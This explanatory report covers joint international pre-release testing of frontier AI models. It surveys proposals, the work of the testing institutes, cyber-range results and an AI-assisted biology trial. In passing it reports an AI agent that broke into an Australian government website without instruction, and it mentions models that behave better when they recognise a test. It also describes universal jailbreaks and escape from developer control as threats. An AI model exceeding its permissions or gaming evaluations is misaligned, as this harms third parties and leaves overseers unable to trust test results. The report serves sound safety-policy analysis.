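# Joint international testing of frontier AI models before release, and the problem of secret military models

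## The proposal and the terms it rests on

Joint testing of AI models is any arrangement in which two or more states share the tests they run on a model, the people who run them, the results, or the decision that follows. Interest in it grew in the summer of 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI laboratories, each called in writing for outside tests of the most capable models before public release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three calls and found them similar, except on whether government should make the final decision. Competitors publicly praised one of the three, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, published on 14 July 2026.

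### Models, weights and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate protections for frontier AI, which it describes as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the thresholds are still to come.

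A law needs a more precise definition than that. Hassabis would classify a model as frontier-class if it reached certain scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that the testing body chooses and updates. Anthropic would instead set criteria for the company. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill covers only companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A small firm with an unusually strong model would therefore be covered by Hassabis's rule but not by Anthropic's.

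A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them and so make the model "open-weight". Anyone can test or modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, notes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that Chinese companies typically publish weights, though China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

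Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on requests and answers. They offer little protection once the weights are public, since a user can retrain the model not to refuse and run it without the filters. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. It is separate from safeguards, because a perfectly obedient model may help a poisoner, and a model with excellent filters may still break into a computer system nobody asked it to touch.

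A pre-release test evaluates a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers or the public can use it. Testers may measure what the model can do at its best, how easily a user can get round its safeguards, or what it does when it works unsupervised. AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models, already do some of this testing. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute with work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse that led the company to improve its systems. OpenAI also says testers should disclose the system they tested, the tools the model had, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the result. Two institutes that differ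 on any of these can get different scores from the same model, so even friendly states need to exchange more than their scores.

### Why cyberattack, biology and alignment

The 2026 proposals focus on nearly the same dangers. Hassabis wants tests for cyber and biological threats and for signs of deception. MacCarthy names cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control. According to Baker Botts's summary, Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

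These are acute risks, meaning dangers of sudden, large-scale harm. AI may also do slow damage, to employment for instance, but a government can watch that build up and change course. Testing comes before release because a government cannot call back a pathogen, or published weights that help people make one.

Evidence for the three is uneven. Cyber incidents have already happened. An OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, and the official review led to 18 recommendations. In October 2026 Hassabis called the year's AI hacks "early warning shots" and said current systems are not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Baker Botts also find that none of the incidents reported by the laboratories comes near the bill's thresholds. The biological risk is still a forecast. "The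 models aren't good enough yet," Hassabis said in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, though he thought they might be in a couple of years. Alignment overlaps with cyber, because an agent that breaks into a system without instructions is both an alignment failure and a cyber incident. The Australian reviewers recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour alongside cyber incidents.

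### Hassabis's plan

The plan responded to events that began in June 2026, when a US export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules to go by. Hoping to avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, and released it widely only after tests with the Commerce Department. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gives this account and quotes Hassabis calling the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

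Hassabis wants the United States to create a body that sets and applies standards for AI. His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private regulator of American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. AI companies would probably pay most of the cost, which he expects to be substantial because the body must attract leading experts and pay for large-scale computing. Most of its board members would be independent technical experts, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

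At first, laboratories would share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that the US government had already pressed developers to submit models a month ahead. The body would test for dangerous capabilities, with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories joining in where national security is at stake. It would also look for attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and work with laboratories on critical weaknesses found after release. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Models below the frontier, such as those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

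The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and retire any that had become too easy. It would write the early tests in consultation with the laboratories and later build its own held-out tests, which developers do not see and so cannot train for. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who urged the US Senate to adopt "preflight" tests in 2023, welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. A reader pointed out under his post that developers can train models to recognise the test if the protocol is public, but that outsiders have trouble telling a rigorous tester from a corrupt one if it is secret.

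The body's most far-reaching power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories if the danger were serious enough. Hassabis gives this power a single clause in his essay, and he does not say what finding would trigger a slowdown or how anyone would check that the companies had slowed.

Hassabis's essay describes a national body, though press accounts called it a global or international watchdog. Its rules could cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, but it could enforce them only through access to the American market. Hassabis hopes international rules will follow, writing that the American effort would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards". TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* identifies China as the clearest gap, because the plan has no way to make Chinese developers submit anything.

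Even the national version of the proposal has since lost its government involvement. Hassabis had hoped for a working body before the end of 2026. By late September a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had turned to a private substitute, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports a target launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. Whether the authority would run tests itself was still undecided, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of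 Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Hassabis himself stopped running Google's AI work in August. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes him as chair of Google DeepMind, with more time for policy.

### Altman's forum and MacCarthy's standards

Two weeks before Hassabis published, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had proposed a forum that would be international from the start. His *Financial Times* article, quoted at length in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), describes a US-led group of governments and independent experts that would set standards and analyse capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology.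 Altman bases the idea on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were still building up their arsenals.

Access is a stronger inducement than any Hassabis offers other states, but it is unclear whether Altman's forum would include China. When Altman suggested it at the G7 summit in June, his colleague Chris Lehane described it to reporters as a space for "different democratic countries", according to Semafor. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and her co-writers agree that such a forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise. But they want a global agency because they think a few companies or powerful states should not decide where the technology goes.

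MacCarthy writes that Washington and Beijing each fear the other will use advanced models to attack its networks, and that each is moving towards banning the other's models. He thinks such bans would be expensive, since many American companies build on Chinese open-weight models. He proposes a neutral technical body to set standards for cyber risk, bioweapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against the standards and certify those that met them. To cover open-weight models, the United States could require the services that distribute them, such as cloud providers and the code-sharing site GitHub, to host foreign models only if they have a US safety certificate.

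Access would therefore depend on an American certificate, even though the standards would be neutral. MacCarthy suggests urging China to set up a comparable regime or to "piggy-back off the US system", and he would have the two governments start by only exchanging information. None of the three proposals creates a body in which American and Chinese testers examine each other's models.

### The argument in six premises

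Hassabis, Altman and MacCarthy each rely on parts of the same argument that joint pre-release testing would substantially reduce acute risk. None of them sets out the argument step by step. It needs six premises.

1. **The dangers cross borders.** This is false if a model's harms fall mainly on the country that built it, or if that country's own tests already protect everyone else.
2. **Tests can detect them.** This is false if dangerous models regularly pass, whether because testers fail to draw out an ability or because a model behaves better when it recognises a test.
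3. **Rivals can test without exposing secrets.** This is false if any test thorough enough to be informative also hands the other side weights, methods or weaknesses it can exploit.
4. **A failed test has consequences.** This is false if a developer can release a failed model, or go on using it, at no serious cost.
5. **The main powers will join.** This is false if the United States or China stays out, or joins on terms that exempt its own developers.
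6. **The models that matter are the ones submitted.** This is false if the most dangerous models are those that testers never see, secret military models among them.

The first premise is the most widely accepted. In November 2026, Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The Australian intrusion is better evidence than any declaration, since the agent belonged to an American company and the website to another state. But harm that crosses borders does not by itself justify joint testing. If American testers had caught the fault, Australia would have been safe without taking part in the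 test. The case for joint testing also requires that states cannot rely on one another's domestic testing, which is easy to believe of the United States and China.

Most of the other premises can hold in part. Tests might catch cyber abilities well and misalignment badly, and joint testing would still be worth having for the cyber danger alone. The last three premises conflict with one another, which is harder to fix. A voluntary review with no penalty is easy to join, and companies lose little by submitting to it, but it stops nothing. If the tester has the power to close a market, a rival state has a reason to stay out, and a developer has a reason to keep its strongest model for internal use. A government that wants a model for its armed forces does not need the market at all.

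## Forms of joint testing, and what states already do

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model called Heron, which is good at finding flaws in web browsers and writing working attacks on them. The company wants to release Heron in six weeks. American and Chinese testers could cooperate on testing it at any of five levels.

The least demanding form is to exchange methods. Each side tells the other which tasks it sets, what tools and how many attempts a model gets, and how it grades the answers. Neither side has to ask the company. The Chinese testers learn nothing about Heron, but they can set Chinese models the same tasks and may catch a similar ability there. Each side will still withhold some details, because a developer can train a model for a test it has seen, and a good test of attack-writing can also teach attack-writing.

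The two institutes could also run the same tests separately. They would agree on a set of tasks, each run them on its own country's models, and then swap scores. Beijing would learn roughly how strong Heron is before its release, though it would have to trust the American figure. The institutes would need to rehearse on a model whose weights both can obtain, so that any difference in scores must come from how they tested.

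Under mutual recognition, each state tests its own developers' models and accepts the other's results. Once American testers had passed Heron, China would let it onto the Chinese market without testing it again, and the United States would do the same for a Chinese model. This may reveal less than swapping scores, since the testing state might share only a certificate. But it takes more trust, because each government would like its own companies to pass.

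If that trust is missing, the two states could test each other's models. Chinese testers would put their own questions to Heron with its filters switched off, and American testers would do the same with a Chinese model, so neither side would have to believe the other's scores. But the Chinese testers would learn what attacks Heron can write and how to get around its refusals. And if Heron ran on the company's servers, the company could read their questions.

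The most demanding arrangement is a joint body with its own laboratory, whose staff would test Heron and report to both governments. No such laboratory exists for frontier AI. The staff could keep their test questions secret from every developer, and neither government could dismiss their findings as the other's propaganda. The two governments would have to agree on who directs the staff, who sees the raw results and who pays. They would also have to make the laboratory secure enough to handle models that both militaries would want.

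### Britain, the United States and the institutes' network

Friendly states have so far exchanged methods and run tests side by side. In 2024 the British and American institutes tested two American models before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute, described the first test in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In December US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on the second, of OpenAI's o1.

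The institutes worked in parallel. *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (MLex, 2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" of Claude's biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. The companies had to agree first. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that both companies signed non-binding memoranda in August 2024, giving the US institute access to their models before and after release. Both models tested were American, and Britain had no comparable models to offer in return. The tests therefore show that a government will let an ally examine its companies' models, but they are weak evidence that rivals would test each other's.

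A wider group has rehearsed joint testing on models that several countries could run. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as the ten members of the institutes' network, which does not include China.

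The network finished its first joint exercise in November 2024, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The testers examined the model's general knowledge, its multilingual ability, and how often it invented answers instead of keeping to the material supplied. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reports that minor differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model, could affect the results. If a treaty set a pass mark without specifying the test method, two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed.

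In February 2025 the network turned to testing models' safeguards in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The testers put translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Mandarin and Cantonese were also tested, although no Chinese institute took part. The testers compared AI graders' verdicts with human reviewers' and found that both the models' safeguards and the AI graders' reliability varied with the language.

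The exercise published in July 2025 tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants cared more about how to test agents than about ranking the models. UK AISI lists nine participants, not including the United States, while Japan AISI counts ten participating countries.

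No model's release depended on these exercises, and none of them covered biological weapons. They showed that institutes on good terms can agree on common tasks and find where their methods differ.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The network has the same ten members as before, and they share a best-practice document (UK AISI, 2026).

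A few governments have begun to move towards recognition. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that in October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to work on interoperable standards that would let each recognise the other's AI security practices, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Recognising a company's security practices is a much smaller step than accepting a foreign test result in place of one's own. The Paris call of November 2026 would put non-sensitive results in a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

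### Testing in the United States and Britain in 2026

The US institute became CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, it had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It now has arrangements with five leading American developers. By November 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

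The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing would be a problem for a foreign partner, because the results are difficult to share even with an ally.

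All this access is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 also provides for developers to share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. But after the freeze on Anthropic's models that same month, a company may not feel free to refuse. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would give the centre a basis in law by requiring the Commerce Department to establish such a body within NIST.

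The centre also has duties that would make it an awkward partner for Beijing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says these include evaluating "adversary" systems for backdoors, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. If the centre failed a Chinese model, a Chinese official would have good reason to ask which of these duties had taken priority. Even so, the centre publishes some of its methods. On 24 November it asked for public comment on draft practices for measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

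Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than its US counterpart but less control over the models. The British government allotted it £240 million in 2025, and it spends about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. The US institute started with $10 million in 2024, which is too old a figure for an exact comparison, but Bloomberg described the British institute as the best-funded government tester in October 2026. Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes in May, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, so both governments can study its models without relying on each other.

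The US government can easily interrupt British access to new models. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American testers had examined them, Politico reported. A senior official defended this as the policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But in a letter quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1.

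Rozen, citing the Telegraph, reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that the administration dropped the request in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute would test the latest models. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If a close ally with an expert institute can lose access for weeks at one office's request, a rival could hardly count on an informal promise of access.

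### China's assessments and its counterpart institute

China requires checks before release, but designed them mainly for other dangers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The assessment deals largely with politically forbidden content, discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy in the service's output. A model could do well on all of these and still be very good at breaking into browsers. The rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

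The dangers that concern Hassabis and MacCarthy appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework of TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Version 2.0, from 2025, discussed loss of human control and AI help with biological weapons. The framework, now in version 3.0, is not binding, so a developer can release a model in China without showing that it followed the framework.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, presents itself abroad as the counterpart of other countries' institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Several of them have evaluated models for serious risks and could exchange methods with foreign testers or run agreed tasks alongside them. But the association cannot order a developer to hand over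 a model, and a developer could still release a model that failed the association's tests.

An American institute seeking a Chinese partner would therefore have to deal with at least two bodies: the association, whose members have the relevant expertise, and the regulator, which has the authority but uses it mostly to control content. Mutual recognition would need a single body with both. The American centre has a similar gap, with expert testers but no general power to demand a model. China's spending on testing is hard to compare with British or American budgets because ministries, laboratories and the companies themselves all do part of the work.

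### What Americans can test without asking

The United States does not need a Chinese partner to test many of China's best models, because their developers publish the weights. After the company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, American testers downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They did not use Z.ai's service, so the company could not see their questions or adjust the model's answers.

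CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, to check that it was running the model correctly. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models on tests of hacking, software, science and mathematics. In ExploitBench, for example, a model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 such flaws. In PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private, the model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

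| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, private tasks) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public tasks) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

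To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that model's chances from 50% to about 91%. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. On a separate scale for cyber ability, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

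Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. The choice of test explains at least part of the disagreement. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. Developers may have trained for the public tasks, or the private tasks may require a different skill. CAISI had the same problem in April with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the model was about two months behind the American frontier by the developer's own figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. Under mutual recognition, the two states would have to settle such differences before either accepted the other's verdict.

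GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for willingness and detail but did not check whether they were correct, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon. The assessment did not test for misalignment.

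Z.ai could rerun the public tests on the same weights and dispute the scores, though it could not check PortBench. Chinese testers have far less access to American models. CAISI ran its ability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer filters off, which the public cannot get. A Chinese institute could at best test the filtered versions on sale, and sometimes not even those. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the June freeze, which restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, began the day before GLM-5.2 came out.

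The American advantage comes late, however. NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after anyone could download the model. By then a bad result could have led to little more than a warning. The testers also saw only the version that Z.ai chose to publish, and the company may have had a stronger one in-house. If Chinese developers keep their best models closed, as MacCarthy expects, American testers will lose even this late access. The United States would then have more to gain from reciprocal testing.

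## What cyber, biological and alignment tests can show

Reciprocal testing is worth its risks only if testers can tell a dangerous model from a safer one. How well they can do this depends on the danger, so a clean result is better evidence in some areas than in others. In cyber tests, they ask whether a model can carry out an attack. In biology, they need to know how much a model adds to what a person could already do. In alignment, they want to predict what a model will do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

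### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, called the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, which the model must find and use to reach the flag. Graders only check whether the model returned the right text, so there is little room for dispute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of those challenges before April 2025.

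A challenge of this kind tests one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step route from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the route. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the testers count how many steps it completes.

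Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI tested a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI concludes from these successes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it a way in. AISI limits its conclusion to this case because nobody was defending the simulated network and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

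Failures are harder to interpret. In April Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second range (a simulated network) that centres on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so AISI could not tell whether the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and a regulator reassured by the April failure would have had to reconsider.

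By then AISI was working on harder ranges. It spent five months building one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has strong security controls and no planted route in. The goal is to recover the scrambled password of one administrator account.

On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

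The result has many caveats, most of them from AISI itself. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start. No security staff responded to the attack, and the testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But the result may also understate what the models can do. They were given only an objective, and AISI expects that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved their performance.

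GPT-6 Astra did less well on a different test. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, tests them on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. GPT-6 Astra therefore has a perfect record on the hardest British range but a poor one on Irregular's harder targets, so its assessment, like that of GLM-5.2, depends on who chooses the test.

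AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards off. In a separate test of the safeguards, specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time British testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and a later one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way round every system they tested.

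### What ten attempts can rule out

AISI ran its ranges about ten times per model, which is too few to rule out much. Suppose testers run Heron, the hypothetical browser-hacking model, ten times on a range and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. To find the highest success rate that is still believable at 95% confidence, the testers look for the p that makes this chance 5%:

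(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures therefore rule out a success rate above about 26%, and nothing lower. If Heron could succeed one time in five, it would still fail ten times running in about 11% of such tests. The limit falls slowly as the testers add runs:

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest true success rate not ruled out (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
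| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | just under 1% |

An attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed even if each attempt has only a 1% chance, since 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If each cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did on Zero Energy, the attacker would spend about $50,000, though failed runs might well take longer and cost more. Testers would have to spend a similar amount to show that the success rate is below 1%. A government can afford that, and it could fit even 300 long runs into 30 days by doing many at once.

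Small samples also make comparisons less certain. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older version in 3 of 10. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. Its success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to believe that it had improved. There is less doubt about GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy. At 95% confidence, its true success rate on Zero Energy as AISI set it up is at least 78%.

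These calculations apply only to the conditions of the test. If the testers gave Heron poor tools, 300 failures would not show what it could do with better ones, however precise the estimate.

### Why a score can rise after the test

A test measures a model together with its prompts, its tools, how long it is allowed to work, and its scaffold, the software that lets it plan, run programs and keep track of a long task. After release, people can improve the prompts, tools or scaffold, or pay for the model to work longer, so they may get more out of the same weights than the testers did.

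The amount of computation a model can use during a test alone makes a large difference to its results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, allowing ten to a thousand times as many tokens as such tests usually do. When a model's working memory filled up, it could replace the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit new answers after a wrong one.

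Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including the cyber ones, and some were still rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models scored higher than older ones at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate the newest models most. The researchers deliberately used simple techniques, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

In the cyber tests, the models also got feedback on whether each attempt had worked. That is realistic for hacking, because intruders usually know whether they have got in. It would be less realistic for biology, where somebody may have to grow cells for days to find out.

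A token limit can hide much of what a model can do, as AISI's own results show. In one set of cyber tests, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates their abilities. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, nearly 30 times the limit. If testers had stopped it at 2.5 million, they would almost certainly have recorded repeated failures.

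If the weights are public, users can also retrain the model. In October 2026 AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but AISI found that further training might undo its effect.

A pass should therefore probably carry an expiry date and the details of tools and resources that OpenAI wants testers to disclose. Rival states would have to agree on a testing budget before either side tested anything. Otherwise each would be tempted to choose a small budget for testing its own developers' models, and could truthfully report that the models had done nothing dangerous.

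### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so every biological test uses a substitute. The cheapest substitute is a set of written questions on virology, laboratory methods or experiments that have gone wrong, which testers can put to a new model in a few days. By December 2025, models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

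A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that an amateur could use it. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. Many laboratory skills, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or recognizing unhealthy cells, are also hard to put in writing.

The alternative is to give half of a group of beginners access to AI and compare how well the two halves do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran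 without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block some answers.

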